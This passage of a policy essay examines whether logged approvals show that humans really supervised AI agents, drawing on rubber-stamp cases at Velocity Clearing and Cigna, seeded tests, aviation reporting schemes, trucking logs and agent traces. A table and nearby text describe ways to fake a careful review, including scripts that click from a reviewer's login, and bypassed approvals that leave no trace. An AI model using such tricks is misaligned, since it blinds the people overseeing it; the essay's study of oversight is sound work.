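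A firm should also not be able to choose whom to name after something has gone wrong. The EU's requirement to set the criteria beforehand is worth copying for agents, but the criteria should also exclude anyone who lacks the power to stop the agent. If a firm had to name the administrator of its database permissions before switching on a deletion agent, it might well find that nobody had that role.

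## When does a recorded sign-off show that someone supervised?

Suppose a finance manager has the power to stop an AI agent's payments, and the log shows that the system accepted an approval for one from her login at 14:02:10. The entry doesn't show whether she was the person using the login, whether she opened the invoice, or whether she compared it with the order. She may have done all of this, or she may have ticked a list of fifty payments without checking them.

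A sign-off is good evidence that a person accepted responsibility, but weak evidence that they examined anything. Evidence of the examination has to come from another record. In each well-documented case of someone signing off without examining anything, that other record was not designed to measure supervision.

### Alerts that a broker closed without investigating

Brokers use surveillance software that flags suspicious trades, and compliance staff review each alert and close it. Closing an alert is a kind of sign-off because it implies that someone judged the trading acceptable. Cboe BYX Exchange's *Disciplinary Decision* (2025) reports that from December 2019 to June 2023, the software at Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey broker, produced nearly 150,000 alerts for spoofing, wash trading and similar practices. The firm closed more than 147,000 of them without any investigation. It closed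 about a third on the day they opened, and staff often closed hundreds or thousands in a single day.

In July 2023 Velocity switched to new software, which produced about 15.2 million alerts. Of the alerts it dealt with, the firm closed nearly all in the same way. In early 2025 over 5.2 million were still unreviewed. Velocity agreed to pay a total of $1 million to FINRA and twelve exchanges, without admitting or denying the violations.

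The workload alone should have worried Velocity's managers. The first system produced about 165 alerts per working day, and the firm at times relied on a single employee to review them, according to FindKnowDo's legal digest *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures*. That left about three minutes per alert, which is tight but might be enough to dismiss the obvious false alarms. The second system produced roughly 39,000 alerts per working day. Even at one minute each, reviewing them would have required about 80 full-time employees.

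Velocity's staff closed surveillance alerts without looking for a repeated pattern, which is how manipulation usually shows up. Closing a single alert quickly isn't misconduct in itself, because most alerts are probably false alarms. The firm's written procedures did not cover whether a customer's total number of alerts mattered.

FINRA's own cross-market surveillance started the case, using data from outside the firm. The dates on which alerts opened and closed then became evidence against Velocity. Velocity had also not switched on the software's check for prearranged trading until December 2022, although other brokers had asked about possible prearranged trades by more than 40 of its customers. Its records of closed alerts could not have revealed this fault. Once on, the check produced over 10,000 alerts in about three months, and nobody reviewed them.

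At other firms, the review happened too late. InvestmentNews' *FINRA fines Osaic Institutions $650k over AML lapses* describes a broker whose policy required an analyst to check certain money-laundering reports at least weekly. Staff were confused about whose job this was. They never checked some reports and checked others up to 24 weeks late. Even if an analyst reads a report of a suspicious wire transfer carefully before signing off, a review 24 weeks late comes months after the money left.

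### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The system checked claims against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses. If a claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

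According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

Each denial letter carried a doctor's name, so the letters did not reveal this. The evidence came from a spreadsheet that Cigna sent its medical directors every month, listing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Cigna kept it to track productivity, so it had good reason to count accurately and no reason to make the reviews look thorough.

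Cigna denied to ProPublica that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Patients then sued. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

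Cigna's defence has some merit. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is a minute for a batch of 50. If all 50 patients had the same blood test with the same diagnosis code, and the policy doesn't cover that combination, a doctor might check the whole batch in a minute without mistakes. But in that case the decision comes from the list, and the doctor has confirmed that the list was applied. Whether that is enough depends on what Cigna promised, and the patients say it promised a medical judgment.

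The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case proceed. At this stage a court assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't settle what the doctors did. According to Courthouse News, the judge thought that letting the system decide as long as "a medical director pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's plain language. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

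Three of the six patients also lost their standing to challenge PxDx because of a missing record. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The patients argued that Cigna routinely hid its use of the system, but they had no evidence of their own, so the court accepted Cigna's account. When a firm holds all the records of its reviews, outsiders may be unable to prove even which process it used.

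The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and two named patients remained. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

Appeals are another, incomplete check on the doctors' sign-offs. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that around 80% of appealed Cigna denials were reversed. That is limited evidence against the sign-offs, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and they often send in information that the first doctor didn't have. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals show almost nothing about the other 95%.

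### Foreclosure affidavits and teaching hospitals

In the "robo-signing" scandal of 2010, US mortgage companies took people's homes using mass-produced affidavits, sworn statements in which an employee claimed personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else all day. He admitted under oath, when questioned by a homeowner's lawyer in Maine, that he didn't check most of what he was swearing to.

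Each affidavit also carried a notary's stamp certifying that Stephan had sworn to it in the notary's presence, but he testified that he hadn't appeared before the notary either. A second signature adds no assurance if the second person is as careless as the first. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion, which covered affidavits like these and other abuses.

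Medicare, the US health programme for older people, had a similar problem with teaching hospitals in the 1990s. It already paid the hospitals for the work of residents, who are doctors in training. Senior doctors could charge Medicare separately for a resident's patient only if they treated the patient themselves or were present when the resident did. Many only countersigned the resident's notes. Federal auditors compared the bills with the patients' charts and looked for any sign, besides the countersignature, that the senior doctor had been there. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania's doctors agreed to pay $30 million.

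Teaching hospitals objected that the rules had been unclear until 1996, and that a missing note doesn't prove a doctor was absent. Both objections have some force. A busy surgeon might have spent an hour teaching at the bedside and written only her initials. After the audits, hospitals required senior doctors to write down that they had been present, and some began inserting the sentence "I was present and examined the patient" from a template, which made it no better as evidence than a signature. Medicare later stated in its billing manual that a record was insufficient if both the resident and the senior doctor had used only template text.

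People are likely to manipulate any record they know a regulator relies on. Cigna's scorecard was revealing partly because nobody had expected an outsider to read it. If insurers had to report seconds per claim to a regulator, some would find a way to increase the number.

### Signals of a real review

Even so, software can record a lot about how a person came to approve something. None of the signals below proves supervision, and each can be faked or have an innocent explanation.

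| Signal | Pattern that suggests a rubber stamp | Innocent explanation | How to fake a better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per review | A few seconds each | The decisions are simple, or the reviewer read the material earlier | Leave each item open for a while before clicking |
| Material opened | Approvals without opening the file | The summary contained everything needed | Open every file without reading it |
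| Rejections and edits | Hardly any | The work is sound | Reject or reword a few harmless items |
| Workload | More items than one person could read | Most are trivial, and the reviewer concentrates on the rest | Spread the approvals across colleagues' logins |
| Escalations | Nothing ever goes to a senior colleague | The reviewer has the expertise to decide | Refer a few easy cases each week |
| Timing | Approval comes after the action | An emergency, or a rule that allows later review | Click in time, and read later or never |

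Time is the easiest of these to interpret, though also the easiest to misread. Suppose a reviewer approves 400 of an AI agent's requests in an hour, an average of 9 seconds each. If each request is a 300-word email, reading one at four words a second takes 75 seconds. Reading all 400 would take more than eight hours, so the reviewer can't have read them all.

A short review time can show that someone didn't read the material, but a long one can't prove that she did, because she may have been on the phone.

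The average also doesn't show how a reviewer divides her time. Two reviewers might each approve 400 requests in an hour, an average of nine seconds per request. One approves a request every nine seconds, while the other spends two minutes on each of the 20 largest payments and about three seconds on each of the other 380. The second may be supervising sensibly if the largest payments carry most of the risk. To tell the two apart, an examiner needs the time spent on each request and some indication of its importance, such as the amount.

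The material a reviewer should open depends on the decision. Cigna's doctors didn't open patients' files, and Cigna maintains that the decision required only the codes and the coverage policy. A regulator could avoid much of this argument by having firms state in advance what a reviewer must see before approving each kind of action. A firm that says its reviewers need only a one-line summary would then have to defend that choice before anything goes wrong.

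A lack of escalations can point to a weakness in the firm rather than in the reviewer, because junior employees who have never been told what to escalate will probably escalate very little. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* describes a broker whose compliance associates reviewed trading alerts and rarely documented escalating them. The firm had no written procedures for evaluating the alerts or for supervising the associates' decisions to close them.

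Combining the signals makes a careful review harder to fake. A reviewer who wants to look careful on every measure has to open each file, wait a plausible time, scroll to the end and occasionally reject something. This saves her little effort compared with reading the file. It is easier for the firm to write a program that does all of this from her login. An examiner might catch a crude program by its regularity, but a better program would add random pauses.

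### Why a perfect approval rate is ambiguous

A reviewer who has never rejected anything looks like a rubber stamp. But if the work is nearly always sound, a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all of it. Let e be the share of requests that contain an error, and c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, her catch rate. If she never rejects sound work, then

chance of no rejections in n requests = (1 − e × c)ⁿ

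Suppose one request in a thousand is faulty and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the faults. If she reviews 400 requests in an hour, her chance of rejecting none is (1 − 0.0009)⁴⁰⁰, or about 70%. A colleague who approves everything unread is certain to reject none, so an hour without rejections does little to show whether anyone read the requests.

A longer record helps if the examiner knows how often requests are faulty. If one in a thousand is, the careful reviewer should find about nine faults in 10,000 requests, and her chance of finding none is roughly one in 8,000, so a perfect approval rate would be very suspicious. If the rate is one in a hundred thousand, even 10,000 approvals in a row mean nothing. The examiner usually can't know the rate, because finding the faults is the reviewer's job.

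Setting a minimum rejection rate would make matters worse. If reviewers had to reject 2% of requests and only 0.1% were faulty, at least 95% of the requests they rejected would be sound.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test places a known error among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. The test works even when the error rate in the real cases is unknown, because the tester knows how many errors were planted.

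Airports use this method to test baggage screeners. Bombs in hand luggage are so rare that a screener may work for thirty years without seeing one, so her skill can't be judged by how many real bombs she has found. Since the late 1990s, X-ray machines at US airports have been able to add a false image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. After the screener decides whether to raise the alarm, the machine tells her that the threat was a test and records whether she found it, without the passenger noticing.

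In an accounts department, a tester could copy a real invoice, change the supplier's bank account number and put it in the queue of payments awaiting approval. The software must block the payment even if the reviewer approves it, or the test could send money to the wrong account.

The statistics are simple when a reviewer catches nothing. If her true catch rate is c, and each test is independent, the chance that she misses all n seeded errors is (1 − c)ⁿ. Suppose she has missed 30 out of 30. To find the highest catch rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, set the chance equal to 5% and solve for c:

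(1 − c)³⁰ = 0.05

c = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The 95% upper bound on her catch rate is therefore about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests, a quick approximation known as the rule of three, gives 10%. A reviewer who caught half of all errors would miss 30 in a row about once in a billion attempts.

| Seeded errors, all missed | 95% upper bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
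| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Detecting a reviewer who approves work without checking it takes far fewer tests than measuring a good reviewer's accuracy precisely. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors has only about a 1% chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses are a strong warning. If a reviewer catches 27 out of 30, her measured rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 98%, so thirty tests would not reliably distinguish an excellent reviewer from a fairly good one.

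A regulator that tests many people needs to be more cautious. If it gave five seeded errors to each of 1,000 reviewers who all catch 60%, about ten would miss all five by chance and could be wrongly accused. With ten errors each, it would expect to wrongly accuse nobody, or one person at most. A sensible procedure would use a few tests to decide whom to look at, and more tests before drawing a conclusion about anyone.

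The tester also has to count false alarms to detect guessing. A reviewer who rejects half of all requests at random will catch about half of the seeded errors, but she will also reject about 1,500 of 3,000 sound requests.

A firm that runs the tests itself will be tempted to leave some of the missed errors out of the results. The digests described earlier offer an easy way to guard against this. Before the test begins, the firm gives the regulator a digest of the full list of seeded errors. Afterwards it hands over the list and the reviewer's decisions, and the regulator checks that the list matches the digest. The firm could still choose errors that are easy to spot, so the regulator should also examine the errors or supply some of its own.

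### The limits of seeded tests

How practical these tests are depends mostly on how many requests a reviewer handles. If 1% of requests are tests, someone who approves 400 an hour will see 30 tests in a day. Someone who approves 20 a day will need 150 working days, or about seven months, to see that many. Raising the share to 5% would cut this to 30 days, but one request in every twenty would waste the reviewer's time. Realistic tests also take longer to write when the work is complicated. Changing an account number takes a minute, while planting a subtle flaw in a 40-page contract might take a lawyer half a day.

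Reviewers learn to recognise tests. An airport has a limited library of false images, so a screener who has seen the same pistol several times may remember it. Test invoices may all arrive on Monday morning or lack the usual email thread. A reviewer who has learned these signs could catch every test and approve everything else unread. Testers can make this harder by building each test from a recent real case and using it only once. They can also compare reviewers' scores with real errors that come to light later. If a reviewer catches 95% of the tests but customers keep reporting mistakes that she approved, the tests have probably stopped measuring her attention.

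The tests may not resemble the errors that matter. A fraud that nobody has thought of yet is much harder to invent for a test than a payment with an extra zero. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been tested with false X-ray images for years. Those attempts covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they show that a workforce can be tested every day on one task and still fail at the job as a whole. They don't show that the images measure X-ray screening badly.

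Testing also changes how carefully people search. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching carefully. Seeded errors counteract this by giving reviewers something to find, which is a good reason to use them even if nobody examines the scores. But if a firm runs 30 tests in one afternoon, the reviewer will be unusually alert, and her catch rate in an ordinary week may be much lower than her test score.

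A catch rate describes a reviewer's habits and can't show what she did on a particular occasion. Someone who catches 90% of seeded errors may still have approved a disastrous payment without reading it. An examiner has to check the log to see whether she opened the invoice, how long she had it open and whether the money had already gone out when she approved it.

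## Should the records be used to punish or to learn?

If an approval log shows how long a manager had an invoice open, an examiner can use it to discipline her for approving the invoice unread. Once managers know this, some will read more carefully, and others will leave the invoice open for a while without reading it. The firm could use the same log to discover that it sends her more invoices than anyone can read. She knows more about that problem than anyone else, but she is unlikely to explain it to someone who may punish her.

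Punishment deters carelessness, but it also gives people a reason to leave things out of a record, describe them vaguely or game the measures in it. A regulator that promises not to punish will learn more, but may protect people who deserve punishment.

A simple calculation shows how much leniency it takes to get an admission. Suppose someone has made a mistake that others will discover with probability d. She faces a penalty F if they do, and a penalty R if she reports it first. If she cares only about the penalty, she will report when

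R < d × F

If a mistake has a 10% chance of being discovered and the penalty is $10,000, someone who stays silent will pay $1,000 on average. Halving the penalty for people who own up would give her no financial reason to confess, because she would still pay $5,000. The discount would have to be more than 90%. If the chance of discovery is 80%, any discount above 20% is enough. People also confess out of conscience and keep quiet out of embarrassment, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that near-total immunity is worth considering mainly for mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden.

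If reporting a violation brings immunity, someone can break a rule on purpose and then report it to escape punishment. Aviation regulators have spent decades writing exceptions to prevent this.

### How US aviation protects its records

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government agency, not a self-regulatory body, but it also depends on records produced by the people it regulates. Many airlines routinely analyse recorder data from ordinary flights, a practice called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). If an analyst notices that crews often descend too fast towards one airport, the airline can change its training before there is an accident. The same data could also show that a particular crew broke a rule.

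Airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part unless a regulation protected them. In July 2000 the FAA proposed to give up punitive use of the data but keep the right to use it in "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, and the FAA dropped the distinction. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) contains the final rule, 14 CFR 13.401, which bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

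In return, the airline must follow a plan approved by the FAA, send the agency summary statistics and tell it about corrective action. Data on individual flights stays with the airline. The FAA might learn the average maximum rate of descent for each type of aircraft at each airport, but not which crew flew which approach. It can then send inspectors to the airport with the worst figures and take action over anything they find there, because the rule protects only the data. It can also withdraw its approval if an airline ignores a problem the data reveals or continues a pattern of violations after a warning. The airline then loses protection for data it collects afterward. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also keeps the information the agency receives from becoming public.

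Flight data shows what an aircraft did but often not why, so the regulator also needs the crew's account. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

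The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it thought a third party could better guarantee anonymity and would therefore receive more reports. Anyone in aviation can report a mistake or hazard to NASA. The form has a strip with the sender's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it, normally without keeping a copy. NASA staffs the system with retired controllers and mechanics and with active and retired pilots, who can understand the reports.

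The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. And if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller, it may still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets them out:

- The violation was inadvertent.
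- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. Only findings of violation count toward the five-year condition, so she can report every mistake she makes without using up her protection. Names stay on reports of crimes, which go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which go to the accident investigators and the FAA.

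Companies can get similar treatment. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) describes a policy under which the agency forgoes enforcement when a company detects its own violation, discloses it and promptly takes steps to keep it from happening again.

### How good is the evidence for protection?

The best evidence that protection increases participation is that airlines and pilots said they would leave the programmes without it. They had an interest in saying so, and nobody tested the threat. When the FAA issued its rule, twelve operators, nearly all of them major airlines, already had FOQA programmes. These operators also had a financial reason to keep the programmes. Early FAA estimates for a fleet of 50 aircraft put the yearly cost at about $760,000 and the yearly savings from fuel, engine maintenance and fewer accidents at $1.65 million.

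The number of reports is hard to interpret because it depends on both how many mistakes people make and what share they report. Two hundred reports could mean 1,000 mistakes with a fifth reported, or 400 with half reported. If reports double after a promise of immunity, people may have become more candid, or they may be filing trivial reports to protect themselves from a fine.

It is harder still to show that protection prevents accidents. Flying became much safer over these decades, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment improved too, and no comparable group of US airlines went without protection. A demonstration project that the FAA began in 1995 found that flight monitoring provides objective safety information unavailable from any other source. That is a good reason to want the data, but it doesn't show how much immunity adds. The case for protection therefore rests mainly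 on a plausible account of incentives and on the fact that the FAA and the airlines have chosen to keep it for fifty years.

### Electronic logs in trucks

US truck drivers keep a record that exists mainly for enforcement. Federal rules limit their working hours, which drivers used to record in paper logbooks that were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, and inspectors check the logs at the roadside. The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

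*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested this by comparing small trucking companies, which the mandate affected most, with large ones. Many large companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate should have changed little for them. A bad winter or a busy freight market would affect both groups, so the researchers subtracted the change at large companies from the change at small ones to estimate the mandate's effect. They used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, with eight large companies as the comparison group, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

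Drivers obeyed the hours rules more often after the mandate. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own summary in MH&L News, reports that inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate. The figure fell to 8.0% in the first months and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018. But unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, became more common. The table compares roughly the first eight months of 2018 with the same months of 2017, without statistical adjustment.

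| Type of company | Unsafe-driving violations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Roughly the same rise |
| Large companies | Up 6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

The published study estimates a smaller rise in unsafe-driving violations at single-truck companies, 26%, and a 43% fall in their hours violations. It concludes that small companies' crashes did not fall relative to those of large companies and "may have increased". One of the researchers went further in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, saying the unsafe driving had likely caused an increase in accidents. The study's wording fits the evidence better.

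Pay is a likely explanation. Most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. A driver who used to drive for 12 hours at 60 miles an hour covered 720 miles. If the log now holds her to the legal limit of 11 hours, she has to average over 65 to cover the same distance. Criminologists call this shift from monitored offences to unmonitored ones offence displacement. The University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* summarises a related study, which found that the mandate limited firms' ability to drive more when freight prices were high. That suggests some drivers had been stretching their hours for money.

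The study is limited because its data ends five months after strict enforcement began. It also counts the unsafe driving that officers recorded, which could have changed if they began stopping more small trucks. An analyst named Bryan, quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, found a large fall in speeding violations across the industry when he compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after. He credited the speed-tracking systems that companies often install alongside the logs. However, his "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force. Both findings could be true, because an industry-wide total can fall while the smallest companies get worse.

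Later data hasn't settled whether the mandate improved safety. The Department of Transportation told Congress that it could not separate the mandate's effect from the effects of the pandemic, new hours rules and a drug-testing database, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. The share of driver inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% four years later, while the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023. In earlier data from 11 carriers, weighted towards larger firms, trucks with electronic hours recorders had a crash rate 11.7% lower than trucks without them, but firms that chose the recorders before they had to may also have been unusually serious about safety.

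Some drivers and device makers also cheated. In November 2026 the government removed 121 logging devices from its approved list, and manufacturers withdrew another 12. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* reports that drivers using some devices could phone a support line to have driving time erased, or upload a false log while an inspector was checking the truck. Some logs showed trucks travelling at 130 miles an hour because someone had recorded a long drive as taking too few hours. The government reinstated one device within a week. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) adds that the government may stop letting manufacturers certify their own devices.

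Truckers and airline pilots differ in much more than how regulators use their records, so comparing them isn't a fair test of punishment against protection. But the trucking evidence shows the danger of disciplining people over one narrow measure. If a self-regulatory body punished reviewers for approving an AI agent's requests in under ten seconds, a firm could comply by letting the agent make small payments without approval. The remaining reviews would take longer, and nobody would check the small payments.

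Enforcement records can also protect the people they monitor. Truck drivers told the government that the devices had stopped dispatchers from pressuring them to break the hours rules. A reviewer could similarly use an approval log to prove that her employer had sent her 400 requests an hour. But employers can use the equipment to monitor workers too. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that trucking companies built their own surveillance of drivers around the mandated devices.

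### How securities regulators combine the two

FINRA uses the same records both to punish and to learn. Its members fix most of the errors on their monthly report cards without a disciplinary case. For lesser violations, FINRA can send a cautionary letter, which doesn't count as formal discipline. It brings formal cases against a few firms, such as Instinet, with large and lasting errors.

This works without immunity because firms must report their orders whether or not they trust FINRA, and matching between firms makes many errors hard to hide. That makes d in the formula high. For messages on personal phones, d is low, which makes it easier to justify the SEC's leniency towards a firm that reported itself.

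A regulator that corrects firms informally may let persistent offenders off lightly, as the NASD did with late trade reports. A firm that discusses its errors frankly with FINRA also takes a risk, because the people it is talking to can open a case.

### A supervisor who admits that she did not read

Suppose an AI agent in an accounts department receives a forged email, changes a supplier's bank details and asks for approval to pay $40,000. A supervisor named Hale approves the payment after three seconds. Two days later the supplier asks for its money, and Hale reports that she never opened the invoice.

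One option is to protect Hale's statement but allow the log to be used in discipline, much as the FAA can act on what its inspectors see but not on flight data. This would do little for Hale, because the log already shows that she spent three seconds on the approval and didn't open the invoice. The self-regulatory body could punish her without using her statement, and the next supervisor will notice. But protecting the log as well would be a mistake, because a supervisor who approved a fraud for a bribe could then keep the best evidence out of the case.

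She could instead report to a separate custodian, as pilots report to NASA. The custodian could remove her name and warn other firms about the forged emails within days. It could also learn things the log doesn't show, for example that the approval screen hid the change of bank details. But a custodian that keeps no names can't tell whether ten such reports came from ten supervisors or from one who never reads what she approves.

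A waiver of penalties like the FAA's would help Hale most, but her mistake might not count as "inadvertent". She didn't mean to lose the money, but she chose to click without reading. A strict definition would exclude nearly every supervisor who approves actions without reading them, and they would stop reporting, while a loose one would cover a supervisor who had decided never to read. The FAA's waiver also excludes accidents, so a body that copied it would have to decide beforehand how much harm counts as an accident.

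The size of the loss also affects how much leniency Hale needs to report the mistake. Once the supplier complains, somebody will probably check the log, so d is high and a moderate discount may be enough to get Hale to speak first. If the bank had rejected the payment, nobody would have had a reason to check, and probably only near-total immunity would get Hale to report the mistake. A self-regulatory body can be most generous with such near misses because no victim has lost anything.

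The body might discipline only people who conceal or repeat a mistake. But Hale's log may show 5,000 other approvals that took three seconds each. If immunity covers only the $40,000 payment, reporting it exposes her to punishment for the others, and a sensible lawyer would tell her to keep quiet. It would be better to cover all the quick approvals, provided she discloses them before anyone asks, and to punish her if she continues the habit. She should lose the protection if she altered the log or took a bribe.

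This should not automatically excuse her employer. If it gave her 400 requests an hour, the body could follow the FAA's approach to flight data and protect the firm only while it corrects the problem. A firm that kept the same workload after her report would lose its protection. The supplier is still owed $40,000, whatever the regulator decides about penalties.

### Proposals for confidential AI incident reporting

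Public databases of AI incidents offer people like Hale little reason to come forward. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which held 657 and 905 entries in May 2024. Anyone can submit a report to either, but reporting is voluntary and neither offers an incentive.

Several proposals borrow from aviation to change this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's confidential reporting system and limited immunity from enforcement as ways to encourage reports. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance that would keep business secrets and personal details confidential. It credits reporting with making aviation and medicine safer, which is plausible but hard to prove, at least for aviation.

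Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of some AI systems to report serious incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, suggests combining this duty with protections from the EU's aviation rule, Regulation 376/2014. That rule makes some reports compulsory, but it also requires regulators to remove identifying details and not to blame reporters for honest mistakes. A law can therefore require reports and still be lenient towards the people who make them. But Article 73 applies to the company that provides the AI system, so it would not by itself require an account from Hale, who works for a company that uses one.

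*Beyond Predictable Paths* also recommends that standard reports avoid narrative text and use broad categories, each with enough reports that nobody can identify a single firm or person. This protects privacy but loses much of what makes a voluntary report useful. "Approved without review" would fit in a category, but explaining that the screen hid the new bank details would probably take a sentence. A custodian could keep the full account for its own analysts and publish only the categories.

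Governments' practice is also starting to attract scrutiny. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses them partly on whether they have an official channel for AI incidents, whether it covers near misses, and whether they have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024. Checking for published records is useful because a channel can exist for years without anyone using it.

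*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. The problem that led the FAA to bring in NASA would be worse for a self-regulatory body for AI, because the body's members would include competitors of the reporting firm. The body could ask a university or government laboratory to receive the reports, and use its own staff only for cases that begin with the logs.

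## What do AI agent logs record today?

A case that begins with the logs depends on what the firm's software happened to record. When an agent works, the model provider logs the requests it receives, the harness can log tool calls and approvals, and each system the agent accesses may keep its own log.

Software development is the natural example because it made up nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Suppose Lind, a developer at an online shop, asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice for shipping, and to deploy the fix. The agent edits a file, runs the tests, saves the change as commit 7f3a (an entry in the code's history) and runs the deployment command. Lind has already allowed it to run tests and make commits, so it asks for her permission only before the edit and before the deployment.

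| Who keeps the record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model requested the deployment command, and the harness sent back a result | Who approved the command, and whether the release really happened |
| Harness | Lind allowed a shell command, which ran for a minute and succeeded | The text of the command, unless the shop chose to log it |
| Code history | Commit 7f3a, under Lind's name, changed two lines | Which tools the agent used, and whether anyone reviewed the change |
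| Deployment system | The shop's deployment login released 7f3a at 10:02:04 | Whether Lind or the agent used the login |

A model provider sees only part of an agent's activity. Anthropic has no reliable way to group separate requests from its API customers into sessions, and it can't tell whether a financial trade its model ordered took place. A customer may also have people checking the agent's work in a system Anthropic never sees.

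The code history, by contrast, records the result but not the process. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a malicious tool or a bypassed approval can change a commit without leaving a trace in it. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases, and propose a signed record that would link each commit to the agent sessions behind it.

An examiner can already join some of these records. The harness and the provider can record the same request number, and the harness can log the commit identifier, which also appears in the code history and the deployment log. This resembles the daisy chain in the CAT, but no rule requires firms to record the shared identifiers. If the shop hasn't turned on detailed logging, the harness's log lacks the commit identifier, and the examiner has to match the records by time.

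### Traces and spans

A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model request or a tool call. It has its own identifier and usually the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one task. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for both, so a firm can collect records from different programs in one place.

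In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each prompt starts a new branch of spans, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*. Every tool call gets a span with two children, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution. This is part of Lind's trace:

| Span | Parent | Start | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lind's prompt | None | 10:00:00 | 190 s |
| 2. Model request | 1 | 10:00:00 | 8 s |
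| 3. File edit | 1 | 10:00:08 | 7 s |
| 4. Wait for permission | 3 | 10:00:08 | 6 s |
| 5. Execution | 3 | 10:00:14 | 1 s |
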